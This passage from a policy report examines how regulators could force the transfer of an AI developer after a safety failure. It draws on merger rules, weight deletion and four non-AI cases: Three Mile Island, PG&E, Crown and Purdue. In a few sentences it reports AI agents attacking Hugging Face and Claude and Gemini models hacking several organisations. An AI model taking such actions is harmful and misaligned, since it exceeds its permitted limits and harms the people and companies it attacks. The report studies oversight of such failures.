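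Trump made this finding about a framework agreement, before the parties had signed the contracts to carry it out. TikTok announced on 22 January 2026 that the venture was in place. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. TikTok had told its staff the month before that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold roughly another 30%. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, joined the venture's board, and other TikTok companies under ByteDance continued to handle advertising and online shopping in the United States.

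By the standards of merger control, ByteDance therefore kept ties of every kind. It would profit from the venture and shared investors with it, the chief executive of ByteDance's subsidiary sat on the venture's board, and the two businesses still had to work together. Whether this amounts to a forbidden operational relationship depends partly on how closely they cooperate in practice. FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, had earlier urged the administration to insist on ending all of ByteDance's operational control, including control of the algorithm. Kate Klonick and Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the public might never know whether the sale complied with the law. No court is publicly known to have decided the question.

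An AI regulator could usefully copy the ban on operational relationships, but should be wary of the 20% line. A threshold for control doesn't cover profit, and a company that wants to keep as much as possible will keep a stake just below it. The procedure was also weak, because the administration certified a deal it had helped to broker, and did so when the deal was still only a plan. Under a safer procedure, officials who hadn't negotiated the sale would make the decision and check again once the new company was operating.

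TikTok's venture could retrain its recommendation system on American users' data while the application kept running. An AI developer's successor would find retraining harder, because training a frontier model from the beginning would take many months and a great deal of money, while lighter retraining might leave the original flaws in place.

### Copies of the weights

The seller of an AI developer can keep copies of its models' weights. The Department of Justice's manual treats a seller's wish to keep rights to intangible assets, such as software or patents, as a warning sign, mainly because the buyer would find it harder to offer anything distinctive. After a safety failure, the more direct danger is that the people who ran the model badly could use their copies to run it again.

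A seller can prove that it has deleted a particular file, but can't prove that no other copy exists. It took OpenAI about a week to find every running copy of one research model, and OpenAI was looking in its own systems and wanted to find them. A regulator could ask for several kinds of evidence instead:

- a list of every saved version of the model and everyone who has had access to it, compared against storage and network logs;
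- encryption of the remaining copies, followed by destruction of the keys in front of an outside witness;
- sworn statements from the seller and from the individuals who had access.

The FTC has already made companies delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy face-recognition models built from customers' pictures and to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Its 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also required the chain to tell outside companies that had received its face-recognition data or models to delete them, and to ask for written confirmation. These orders help by making lying risky, but a hidden copy of a frontier model would be far more valuable than anything Everalbum had.

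The seller would have to delete more than the final weights. Earlier saved versions, training data and code would let it rebuild the model at some cost. Smaller models that the seller had trained on the model's answers might reproduce much of what the original could do. A regulator could not reliably detect a retained copy afterwards, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres but running a finished one takes far less hardware, which a company could easily hide among its ordinary servers.

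Partners may hold copies too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on restricting or withdrawing dangerous models after release, advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to take particular care when a partner has the weights. Like the original developer, a successor can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model only while it controls the model. If a cloud company runs its own copy under an old licence, the successor could switch the model off for its own customers while the cloud company kept selling it.

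Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and an order that bound only OpenAI would not necessarily end them. Before approving a sale, a regulator would need to see every licence and know whether the successor could make the licensee stop using a dangerous model. If the licensee shared responsibility for the safety failure, the regulator might have to require it to give up the licence, perhaps with compensation.

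### Computing, staff and shared investors

Merger rules allow a buyer to depend on the seller for a short time. The CMA accepts interim supplies or services for a limited period, and the Department of Justice worries that a longer arrangement would leave the buyer reliant on its rival. A year may be enough to find a new supplier of office software or raw materials. A frontier developer might need much longer to replace its computing supplier, because data centres take years to build and other customers have often reserved the existing capacity.

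During that time, an old owner that supplied the computing could raise prices, give other customers priority or end the contract. It might also learn when the successor was training a new model, how large the model was and whether training had stopped. An approved contract could fix the price and capacity, restrict the grounds for ending the service, and keep the supplier's staff away from the weights and from information about training runs. It should also have an end date, even if it is three years away.

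The FTC accepted a similar compromise in 2018, when Northrop Grumman, which builds missile systems, bought Orbital ATK, which made the rocket motors they need. According to Arnold & Porter, Northrop had to sell motors to its three competitors and set up a firewall, meaning rules to stop information passing between the motor business and the rest of the company. The Department of Justice seldom uses firewalls because it thinks people are likely to collaborate in spite of them. Encryption and access controls could enforce part of the separation in AI computing, but the supplier would still see how much electricity and hardware its customer was using.

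If only a few people can make a business work, the Department of Justice questions whether a sale is suitable at all, because the buyer may not be able to keep them. The department can temporarily stop the seller from rehiring staff, and the CMA generally allows such protection for up to a year. These rules are meant for buyers that want the key employees, but after a safety failure, some of the people who understand a model best may be the ones who ignored the warnings.

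A regulator would need one rule for engineers and another for the managers responsible for the failure. The first would stop the old owners from luring away engineers the successor needs. The second would let those managers explain what they know, for example in recorded interviews, without managing anything. Engineers who move to the successor but keep unvested shares in the old company would still gain if it did well, so the successor should replace those shares with its own or with cash.

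Some investors hold stakes in many developers at once. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for frontier training, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to OpenAI's announcement. It had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia therefore had a stake in the company whose agents carried out the July attack and was buying the company they attacked.

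At the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in the spring, $30 billion would buy about 3.5% of the company, which is below every ownership threshold in use elsewhere. Nvidia's influence comes at least as much from its chips, because it can affect which developers get scarce hardware and when. A regulator would miss this influence if it counted only shares, but rejecting every bidder with a link to Nvidia would probably leave no bidders.

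A regulator can judge independence by looking for ties to those responsible for the failure, rather than ties to the industry. Nobody has publicly found that Nvidia contributed to the Hugging Face attack, so Nvidia's holdings would not by themselves count against a successor to OpenAI. They should still be disclosed, since they could become relevant if an inquiry found that an investor had pressed for faster testing. An investor with stakes in two companies could also have reasons to discourage one from suing the other.

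### Four bidders for an invented developer

Suppose a cloud supplier owns 27% of an AI developer and a charitable foundation owns 26%. Three executives own 2% between them, and employees and investment funds own the other 45%. After a serious safety failure, an inquiry finds that the executives restarted a dangerous test. It also holds the supplier responsible because its board representative knew of the warnings and pressed for the restart. The inquiry clears the foundation. A court then orders a sale, and four buyers bid.

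| Bidder | Ownership | Money | People | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud supplier | Fails: a responsible party would own everything | Fails: it would take all the profit | Could appoint new managers, but would choose them itself | Fails: it would hold the weights and the computing |
| A rival laboratory | The supplier owns 10% of the rival | Pays cash | Has its own managers | Rents half its computing from the supplier |
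| A spin-off led by former staff | The old shareholders would keep the same percentages | Needs a loan from the old company | Its leader resigned before the failure | Uses the supplier for all its computing |
| A public body | None | Pays cash | Has to keep most of the old staff | Uses the supplier for all its computing |

No condition could make the supplier independent, because it is one of the parties that the sale is meant to remove. If the inquiry had cleared the supplier, it might have been an acceptable buyer. It could then have bought out the three executives for cash and dismissed them, and the regulator's remaining concerns would have been competition and the supplier's wish to sell more computing. Whether a bidder is acceptable can depend on what the inquiry finds, so the inquiry should come before the test.

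The rival could qualify as independent if the supplier sold its 10% stake, or gave up its votes and its access to confidential information. Selling would be the better option, because a supplier that kept its stake would still profit from the rival's new business. Competition officials might object to one laboratory absorbing another, and the regulator would have to check that the rival's own safety record was better.

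The spin-off has the most sympathetic leader but is the least separate of the three that could be repaired. If it simply gave shares to the old owners, the supplier would own 27% of the new company too. A trustee could instead take the shares due to the supplier and the executives, leave them unvoted, and sell them within a year. Only 71% of the shares would then be voting, so the foundation's 26% would become about 37% of the votes. That may be welcome, but the regulator should decide whether it wants the foundation to have that much influence before it stops the others from voting. The spin-off would also have to borrow elsewhere, and a court might still make it pay for harm the old company caused.

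A public body is the most independent in its ownership and finances. It might be the least able to run the business, and it would have a conflict of interest if other parts of the government were large customers. Keeping the old staff would be less of a problem if the three executives left and nobody who still informally answered to them took over their decisions.

The rival, the spin-off and the public body would all need the supplier's computing, at least at first, so it would make sense for the court to settle the terms of supply before inviting bids. Otherwise the supplier could offer better terms to the bidder it preferred and effectively choose its own successor.

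### What a share of revenue would do

Suppose the winning bidder can't raise the full price, and instead promises the former shareholders 20% of the developer's revenue for five years. In the second year, the developer's engineers find a fault in a new model. Fixing it would delay the release and reduce revenue by $10 billion, so the former shareholders would lose $2 billion.

If the former owners divided the payments according to their old holdings, the supplier would lose $540 million, the foundation $520 million, the executives $40 million, and the employees and funds $900 million. Those responsible, the supplier and the executives, would lose only $580 million of the $2 billion. The successor would lose the other $8 billion in revenue, so it would have a much stronger reason to hurry than its former owners. The revenue share even reduces the successor's loss, which would otherwise be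 $10 billion.

The share matters most when the people who receive it can affect the release. They might have a seat on the board, a veto over the budget or a right to take the company back if payments fall below a minimum. The supplier could threaten to reduce computing capacity. Any of these would give those responsible both a reason and a means to oppose the delay. If they had no such power, the $2 billion would put little pressure on the engineers, but those responsible would still profit from the developer, which is itself a reason to object.

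The length of the revenue share also matters. Customers may wait for the new model, which would delay some of the $10 billion. The former owners would still get most of their money eventually if their share were permanent, but with a five-year share they would get nothing from revenue that slipped into the sixth year. An end date therefore limits how long the financial tie lasts but makes the former owners more impatient in the meantime.

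Guaranteed payments could be worse for safety. If the successor owed the old owners a fixed minimum each year, and delaying a model's release cut revenue below the level used to set that minimum, the successor would bear more of the loss itself. A successor with little cash might release the model to avoid defaulting.

The revenue share may not be the supplier's largest tie to the developer. Suppose the developer spends half its revenue on the supplier's computing and cuts that spending in proportion during the delay. The supplier would lose $5 billion in sales, about nine times its $540 million share of the lost payments. Sales are not profit, and the supplier might rent the idle machines to somebody else. But a regulator that banned the revenue share and ignored the cloud contract could easily remove the smaller incentive and leave the larger one.

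The Department of Justice's manual strongly discourages payments that depend on how well a buyer performs. A fixed price held in escrow and released on dates unrelated to the company's products would avoid most of the problems with such payments. The old owners would probably get less because they couldn't share in an unexpected success. A bidder without enough cash might have to find new investors or drop out.

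## Have sales, spin-offs and supervised handovers made failed companies safer or more trusted?

A regulator can examine a buyer's ties before a sale, but it takes years to find out whether the business has become safer. Four older cases outside AI took different approaches. The owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant transferred the plant to a new operating company. California let Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) keep its licence after a deadly fire, but set out in advance how the company could lose it. Australian regulators supervised the casino company Crown Resorts and approved its sale to a new owner. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, has passed its business to a company that excludes its former owners, the Sackler family.

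None of these cases proves that a transfer makes a company safer. Three Mile Island offers the best evidence because the new operator kept running reactors for more than a decade after regulators declared it fit, but its record was mixed.

### A new operator under the same parent

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of the core melted. Metropolitan Edison (Met-Ed) ran both reactors and owned the plant jointly with two other electricity companies. All three belonged to General Public Utilities (GPU). Unit 1, which had shut down for refuelling in February, was undamaged. In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until a public hearing had established whether Met-Ed could run it safely.

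GPU announced a separate nuclear company in January 1980. An internal memo, GPU's *New Organization for Nuclear Activities* (1980), presented the decision as top management's commitment to run its reactors with "maximum consideration for safety". The new company, GPU Nuclear, replaced Met-Ed as the operator in January 1982. According to Dickinson College, this was meant to dissociate the company's current actions from those at the time of the accident.

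GPU Nuclear would have failed most tests of independence, because it had the same parent as Met-Ed and took over the same reactor and many of the same staff. The NRC therefore had to decide whether enough had changed inside the company to make up for the unchanged ownership.

### The inquiry into integrity

The NRC examined GPU Nuclear's competence and its integrity. Competence was fairly easy to define as having enough staff and resources and a sensible organisation. To judge integrity, the commissioners asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the company had the character to run the plant safely and obey the rules. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) lists the relevant qualities as candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow regulations and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. The commissioners looked at the company's pattern of conduct, including how it had corrected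 its mistakes.

They had expected the licensing board, the panel that heard the evidence, to decide in just under a year, but new problems kept appearing. Operators had cheated in their licensing examinations after the accident. Harold Hartman, a former operator, alleged that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident. Prosecutors charged Met-Ed over the tests, and a court convicted it in February 1984 after it pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others. Investigators also concluded that managers at Bechtel, a clean-up contractor, had harassed an employee who raised safety concerns, and that GPU Nuclear had known about it.

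After reviewing nine investigations, the NRC's staff wrote in *TMI-1 Restart* in July 1984 that they would probably have judged Met-Ed unfit if they had known, during the original hearing, about its whole pattern of conduct. They still found GPU Nuclear acceptable because of its repairs, its later performance and the record of its current senior managers.

The opposite verdicts on two subsidiaries of one parent make sense only if the people had changed, and many had. Of GPU Nuclear's twelve most senior employees, eight had joined the group after the accident, and three of the other four had never been involved with Met-Ed. Of Unit 1's 435 managers, technical specialists and licensed operators, 235 had joined since the accident and 100 came from other parts of GPU, leaving about 100 who had presumably worked for Met-Ed. The company had also spent heavily on staff and training. About 915 employees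 worked on Unit 1, up from 315 before the accident, and the training department had grown from seven people to 55.

GPU promised in 1983 that nobody licensed to operate Unit 2 would operate Unit 1, with one exception. In February 1985 the NRC turned this promise into a broader condition. Unit 2's operators, shift supervisors and foremen from before the accident, and the holders of five more senior posts, needed the commissioners' permission to take a responsible management or operating job at Unit 1. The condition was based on the posts people had held, so the NRC didn't have to decide how much each person had contributed to the accident.

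The exception was Michael Ross, the manager of operations at Unit 1. The licensing board had called him possibly the most important member of the operating team for public safety, and investigators had cleared him of involvement in the false tests. Another employee, Charles Husted, lost any supervisory role in training unlicensed staff, but the commissioners let him request a hearing. Both decisions show the value of reviewing individuals after a broad exclusion.

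GPU Nuclear's president, Robert Arnold, moved to non-nuclear work, and Philip Clark replaced him. Three outside directors joined the board and formed a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee. The committee had its own staff to monitor the reactors, and its reports went to the NRC and the public.

The changes left Herman Dieckamp as president of the parent company, GPU, and a director of its subsidiary, GPU Nuclear. In May 1979 he had told a congressman that there was no evidence anyone had recognised a sudden rise in pressure as a sign of core damage when it happened. In 1985 the licensing board was still considering whether he had been truthful. The commissioners decided not to wait for its conclusion, because Dieckamp no longer ran GPU Nuclear day to day and its managers could take safety and budget questions to GPU's board without going through him.

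### The 1985 restart

Four of the five commissioners voted on 29 May 1985 to let Unit 1 run again. By then the licensing board had held more than 155 days of hearings with 13 parties. The commissioners explained that the law required them to lift an emergency shutdown once the company had resolved the concerns behind it. They also said that money had not influenced their decision, although GPU Nuclear had told them that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million.

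James Asselstine dissented, writing that his colleagues had treated each new transgression separately and had been satisfied with "shuffling around individuals". He thought the important question was whether the company itself could be trusted to give the NRC accurate information, since inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant. He also pointed out that both disputes about integrity and equipment damage had caused the delay. In 1981 a corrosive chemical had badly damaged Unit 1's steam generators, and the repairs took years.

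The NRC's staff had at one point proposed limiting the reactor to 25% of full power and keeping inspectors there around the clock. The commissioners had just found that integrity was adequate, so they rejected both ideas as safeguards against poor integrity. But because the reactor had been idle for six years, they required GPU Nuclear to raise the reactor's power in approved stages. They also ordered closer oversight, with special inspection reports after six and twelve months of operation.

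Opponents went to court, and a federal appeals court put the restart on hold in June. In *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court refused on 2 October to extend that pause, and GPU Nuclear restarted the reactor the next day.

### GPU Nuclear's later record

The early results at Unit 1 were good. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) Final Report* (1989), which covers November 1987 to January 1989, found that GPU Nuclear was continuing to run the reactor in a "competent and safe manner" and that managers were paying effective attention to nuclear safety. Unit 1 closed in 2019, two decades after GPU sold it, without ever having an accident like Unit 2's. But core meltdowns are so rare that a poorly run reactor would probably have avoided one too.

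GPU Nuclear's other plant, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, did worse. The NRC's report to Congress for the third quarter of 1987 listed a "significant degradation of plant safety" there. On 11 September 1987, the plant violated a safety limit, and part of the printed alarm record was destroyed. With *Report on Destruction of a Portion of Sequence of Alarm Tape*, Clark (1988) sent the NRC the remaining volumes of an investigation the company had received from Edwin Stier.

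The destruction of the alarm record is the most troubling part of GPU Nuclear's later history because Met-Ed's conviction had also concerned safety records. Oyster Creek had never belonged to Met-Ed, so this wasn't simply the old staff repeating an old offence. It happened under the new company, more than three years after the outside directors had joined its board. However, GPU Nuclear gave the NRC a long report on the episode within about seven months, which compares well with Met-Ed's response to the NRC after the 1979 accident.

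Smaller violations followed in the 1990s. The NRC proposed a $50,000 fine after water in Oyster Creek's reactor rose above a temperature limit in January 1993. That August, the NRC (1993) proposed a further $75,000 fine because workers had entered a high-radiation area to begin decontamination, one of them before adequate radiation surveys had been done. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) proposed the largest of the three fines, $210,000, for Three Mile Island itself after five inspections.

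Part of the $210,000 was for mistakes in classifying equipment by its importance to safety. The NRC later cited Oyster Creek for similar mistakes and noted that the two plants shared corporate procedures. A specialist operator can spread bad procedures across its plants as well as good practice.

These penalties total $335,000, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many violations inspectors found at comparable plants. But they show that being declared fit in 1985 did not guarantee good conduct afterwards. The new company's safety committee was more than a temporary concession to get the reactor restarted, because in 1989 it was still evaluating operators, maintenance and compliance at both plants, according to a GPU Nuclear report.

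### PG&E and the threat of losing its licence

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook on a PG&E power line broke, starting the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of Paradise, California, and killed 85 people. PG&E was already on criminal probation over a gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

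The company replaced most of its directors and had several chief executives in quick succession, but its shareholders kept a stake and nobody forced a sale. A trust for victims of the fires the company caused received about 22% of its shares as part of their compensation, so the value of that compensation depended partly on the company's share price.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved PG&E's exit from bankruptcy in 2020 on condition that it accept a new enforcement process. The process has six steps:

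1. more frequent reporting and a corrective action plan;
2. direct CPUC oversight of management and operations;
3. an independent monitor;
4. a chief restructuring officer;
5. a receiver;
6. a review of PG&E's licence, which can end in its loss.

Specified events trigger each step. CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) lets the regulator take the steps in order or go straight to whichever one fits the event. It also sets conditions for leaving a step. PG&E can leave Step 2, for example, once the CPUC formally finds that it has carried out its corrective plan on time. If PG&E has made good progress but still needs monitoring, the regulator can move it back to Step 1. Anthropic had no comparable guide in June 2026.

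The CPUC has used only the first step of its enhanced oversight process for PG&E. Its staff began gathering facts in November 2020, and the commissioners imposed Step 1 on 15 April 2021, according to the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. They did so because an audit had found that PG&E did more tree-cutting around lower-risk power lines than around high-risk ones in 2020, Utility Dive reported. PG&E submitted a plan in May and its first progress report in August. The CPUC said PG&E could leave the process only by showing that it was putting high-risk lines first in 2021. The regulator released it from Step 1 in late 2022.

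A separate law of 2020 allows California to form a nonprofit corporation, Golden State Energy, that could take over PG&E's service if the company lost its licence. Jarosz's *California intensifies PG&E oversight for tree trimming failures* describes the process as ending with the loss of the licence and a state takeover. This would be less automatic than it sounds, because the sixth step begins with a review and the state would have to pay for what it took. California has not used this law to take over PG&E. Still, providing for a successor in law makes the threat more believable, because a regulator can't shut down a company that supplies electricity to millions of people unless another supplier is ready to replace it.

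The early safety record was terrible. In July 2021, three months after Step 1 began, a tree touched a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The regulator didn't move the company to a higher step. When PG&E's probation ended in January 2022, William Alsup, the federal judge who had supervised it, called the company "a continuing menace to California". He counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during its five years on probation.

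PG&E's record then improved, and its equipment started no fire on the scale of Dixie from 2022 to 2024. The company reported that in 2022 ignitions in high-risk areas fell by about two-thirds on lines with a new setting that cuts the power within a fraction of a second of a fault. The setting also causes sudden blackouts, so some of the extra safety came with a less reliable supply for customers. Wet winters probably helped as well.

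The six-step process probably deserves little credit for this improvement, because Step 1 concerned where PG&E cut trees, while the clearest gain came from an electrical setting. The threat of harsher steps may have made managers more willing to accept the blackouts, but the cost of another fire may have done so too. The case still shows that a company's safety record can improve without a new owner, though many people may be harmed before it does.

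### Crown Resorts and its largest shareholder

Crown ran casinos in Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. In its *Address to media*, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), which regulates the Melbourne casino, listed what had gone wrong there: illegal activities, tax avoidance, money laundering, criminal associations and serious harm to vulnerable people. In 2021 and 2022, inquiries in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia found Crown unsuitable to run its casinos.

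James Packer's private company owned about 37% of Crown. He had left the board in 2018 but still had a great deal of influence, and Crown had been giving him confidential information. Under pressure from the New South Wales inquiry, Crown ended that arrangement. The representatives of Packer's company left the board, and his company promised not to seek new seats for several years. Victoria's inquiry then recommended that his company cut its stake to 5% by September 2024. Regulators dealt with his influence straight away but gave him longer to sell his shares, which made a sale at a very low price less likely.

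Victoria let Crown keep running its Melbourne casino so as not to hurt innocent people such as employees and suppliers, according to Business News Australia's *Crown Melbourne deemed suitable to run casino*. From January 2022 the barrister Stephen O'Bryan supervised the business as special manager. According to the Office of the Special Manager, he could monitor the reforms and, if necessary, direct the casino's operations. This gave him more power than an ordinary monitor, although Crown's own managers still ran the casino.

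Blackstone, an American investment firm that already owned about 10% of Crown, bought the rest in June 2022. Regulators in all three states had to approve it as the new owner. The price valued Crown at A$8.9 billion, so Packer's company received roughly A$3.3 billion. The sale ended his influence and his share of future profits, but Blackstone paid him in full for his shares.

### How Crown became suitable again

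According to the Office of the Special Manager's *Special Manager's Activity Report* (2023), the VGCCC had 90 days after receiving O'Bryan's final report to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest. Victoria's law put the burden on Crown, which would lose the licence unless the VGCCC was clearly satisfied on both points.

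The VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), dated 13 March and announced on 26 March, answered yes to both questions. The New South Wales regulator reached a similar conclusion about Crown's Sydney casino in April.

The VGCCC's chair, Fran Thorn, said that the regulator had also made arrangements to handle a finding of unsuitability, so that fear of disruption would not decide the matter. This makes the favourable verdict more credible, because a regulator with no plan for a company losing its licence has a strong reason to find the company fit.

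However, the decision was partly a prediction, because Crown regained its suitability before it had finished changing. The Office of the Special Manager's *Special Manager's Final Report* (2023) describes a three-year plan to transform the Melbourne casino, with "at least some measurable outcomes". Crown had only recently approved this plan when O'Bryan wrote his report. He ordered the company to follow the plan until his term ended in June 2024, and the VGCCC said it would issue its own order requiring further reform.

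Fines are a poor guide to Crown's conduct under Blackstone. The VGCCC fined Crown A$120 million in November 2022, and a federal court approved a A$450 million penalty for breaches of money-laundering law in 2023. Both penalties came after the sale but were for conduct before it, so counting penalties by date would make Crown look worse under its new owner. Investigators need to record when each violation happened, and wait several years for violations under the new owner to come to light.

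Blackstone's contribution is also uncertain. Crown had already replaced many directors and executives before the sale, and O'Bryan had been supervising it for nearly six months. The VGCCC credited Crown with fixing failures in risk management and strengthening its integrity framework, but these changes might have happened under Packer too, given the threat to the licence. The sale's clearest effect was to remove a dominant shareholder whose influence the inquiries had criticised.

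### From Purdue to Knoa

Purdue marketed opioid painkillers for decades under the Sackler family. The New York Attorney General (2025) blames its aggressive and misleading marketing for waves of addiction and overdoses. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about OxyContin's risks and agreed to five years of federal compliance oversight, but the Sacklers kept the business. In 2020, Purdue itself pleaded guilty to crimes that had begun in 2007, so oversight under the same owners had failed.

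The Sackler family stepped away from Purdue Pharma in 2018, according to the Hartford Business Journal, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its first bankruptcy plan would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits, even by people who had not agreed to the plan. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024. Under the revised plan, creditors can keep their claims against the family if they accept a smaller payment. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that more than 99% of voting creditors supported it. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025.

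Purdue's successor, Knoa Pharma (2026), announced that it began operating on 1 May 2026, the day Purdue permanently closed. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, written by Purdue's own lawyers, says that a nonprofit, the Knoa Foundation, owns the new company and that the company doesn't have to maximise its profits. NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026) reports that the board has experience in government and healthcare. The company says its leaders have no earlier ties to Purdue.

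This is the cleanest break of the four. The Sacklers have no role in Knoa, and they are paying about $6.5 billion over 15 years instead of being paid for the business. They owe the money under a separate contract with a trust, National Opioid Settlement's *Master Settlement Agreement* (2026), which sorts the family's obligations into payment groups, each with its own credit support. Knoa therefore doesn't have to collect from the family or negotiate with it, which avoids the continuing contact that merger officials dislike.

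The business has changed less than its ownership. Knoa received nearly all of Purdue's operating assets and still makes opioids, as the Hartford Business Journal's *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect* notes. It may not promote opioids, lobby, or tie staff pay to opioid sales, and an independent monitor checks that it complies. The restrictions matter because Knoa's revenue pays for overdose-reversal drugs and addiction treatment. Without the restrictions, people who depend on that money could have a reason to want higher opioid sales.

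By late November 2026, Knoa had been operating for less than seven months, too short a time to judge it. Overdose deaths won't be a useful measure, because they were already falling in New York before the handover and illegal fentanyl has caused most of the recent deaths nationally. The monitor's reports would be better evidence, especially if they recorded a breach of the ban on promotion. But even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the change of owner helped, because the ban and the monitor were in place while Purdue was bankrupt, and Purdue had stopped promoting opioids to doctors in 2018.

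### Comparing the outcomes

| | Three Mile Island | PG&E | Crown | Purdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Partial meltdown, falsified leak tests | Fire that killed 85 people | Money laundering and harm to gamblers | Misleading marketing of opioids |
| New arrangement | New operator, same parent | Same company, mostly new directors | New owner, after supervision began | New company owned by a foundation |
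| Who was excluded | Certain Unit 2 staff, unless the NRC agreed | Nobody by name under the six steps | Packer's company, first from influence and then as an owner | The Sackler family |
| Who approved it | The NRC | The CPUC and a bankruptcy court | Regulators in three states | A bankruptcy court, after a creditors' vote |
| Main conditions | Outside directors, a safety committee, power raised in stages | Six steps that could end in loss of the licence | Binding directions and a three-year plan | No promotion of opioids, an independent monitor |
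| Official verdict | Fit to restart, 1985 | Released from Step 1, 2022 | Suitable in Melbourne and Sydney, 2024 | No later verdict on Knoa |
| Later record | Good early reviews of Unit 1, serious lapses at Oyster Creek | The Dixie Fire, then fewer ignitions | Large fines for older conduct | Too early to judge |

The official verdicts and the later records measure different things. The NRC declared GPU Nuclear fit in 1985, and within about two years the company was in serious trouble at its other plant. The CPUC released PG&E from Step 1 because of where it had cut trees, which is only one influence on how many fires PG&E starts. The CPUC also proposed a broader set of safety metrics for the six-step process. Such metrics are useful if a regulator chooses them before the handover, when nobody knows which ones will make the new arrangement look successful.

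None of the four cases has a control group, so we can't know how Unit 1 would have done under Met-Ed after 1985, or Crown under Packer's company after 2022. For Three Mile Island, reactors that kept their old operators offer a rough comparison. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules for every American reactor and the industry set up its own inspection body, and those reactors improved too. Some of the progress at Unit 1 would therefore probably have happened under Met-Ed.

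Chance can also make a company seem to recover. Regulators intervene after a company's worst year, and most companies do better the following year, whoever is in charge. This effect is particularly strong for wildfires, which depend on wind and rain. Four famous cases also can't represent all the companies that changed hands quietly after a failure, or those that repaired themselves without attracting much attention.

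The effects of the reforms are as hard to separate from those of the transfers here as they were at Cruise and Uber. GPU Nuclear got a new name, new managers, nearly three times as many staff for Unit 1 and a much larger training department. The new managers, the extra staff or the training could each explain its good early reviews. The new name is the least plausible explanation, which is a reason to be sceptical of a spin-off that changes little else.

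There is even less evidence on public trust. No known published survey measured trust in any of the four companies both before and after the change. The vote on Purdue's plan is a poor substitute, since creditors were deciding whether to accept a settlement and could support it while distrusting everyone involved. San Francisco offered to buy PG&E's local power lines for $2.5 billion in 2019 and kept pursuing the purchase after the company left bankruptcy. That may reflect distrust, but the city also hoped for cheaper electricity.

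The most direct evidence of public opinion comes from Pennsylvania. On 18 May 1982, more than four months after GPU Nuclear had replaced Met-Ed, a majority of voters in each of three counties near Three Mile Island opposed restarting Unit 1 in a non-binding referendum. They may have objected to nuclear power or to the unfinished clean-up next door as much as to the company, but the new operator had evidently not persuaded them. In 1985 the NRC called such votes a valuable indication of public concern, but said local opposition was not grounds for refusing the restart because Congress had told it to judge whether a reactor met its safety rules.

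## When would a transfer do more harm than correction under the existing owners

Most of what outsiders know about safety failures at AI developers comes from the developers themselves. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before concluding that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies the previous May. If owners expected to lose their companies over what a review found, they would have a good reason not to order one. There would probably be fewer reviews like Anthropic's, and journalists would have to find more of the failures.

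### When does disclosure pay?

Suppose a developer cares only about its own losses and discovers a failure that nobody outside knows about. Disclosing it would cost the developer D in fines, repairs and lost customers. If it stays silent, outsiders will discover the failure with probability p, and being found out will cost it L. The developer discloses if D is less than p × L.

Let D, the developer's loss from disclosing a failure, be 5. Let L, its loss from losing control of the company, be 100, and let p, the chance that a hidden failure is discovered, be 20%. Hiding the failure then has an expected loss of 20, so the developer is better off by 15 if it discloses. But if regulators force a transfer after every serious failure, however they learn of it, the developer loses 100 by disclosing and still expects to lose only 20 by hiding, so it hides the failure. Better detection can't fix this,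 because even a developer certain to be found out would lose 100 whether or not it disclosed.

The usual answer is to reserve transfers for developers that conceal a failure or don't correct it. A developer that discloses a failure and corrects it would lose only the ordinary 5. The threat of a transfer is useful because fines may be too small to discourage developers from hiding failures. Cruise's penalties for withholding information, for example, were tiny compared with what GM had spent on the company.

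| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer only for hiding a failure | 5 | 20% of 100 = 20 | Disclose |
| Transfer after any serious failure | 100 | 20% of 100 = 20 | Hide |
| A fine of 15 for hiding, and no transfer | 5 | 20% of 15 = 3 | Hide |
| Transfer only for hiding, with a 3% chance of discovery | 5 | 3% of 100 = 3 | Hide |
| A sale at a good price for hiding, which costs the owners only 10 | 5 | 20% of 10 = 2 | Hide |

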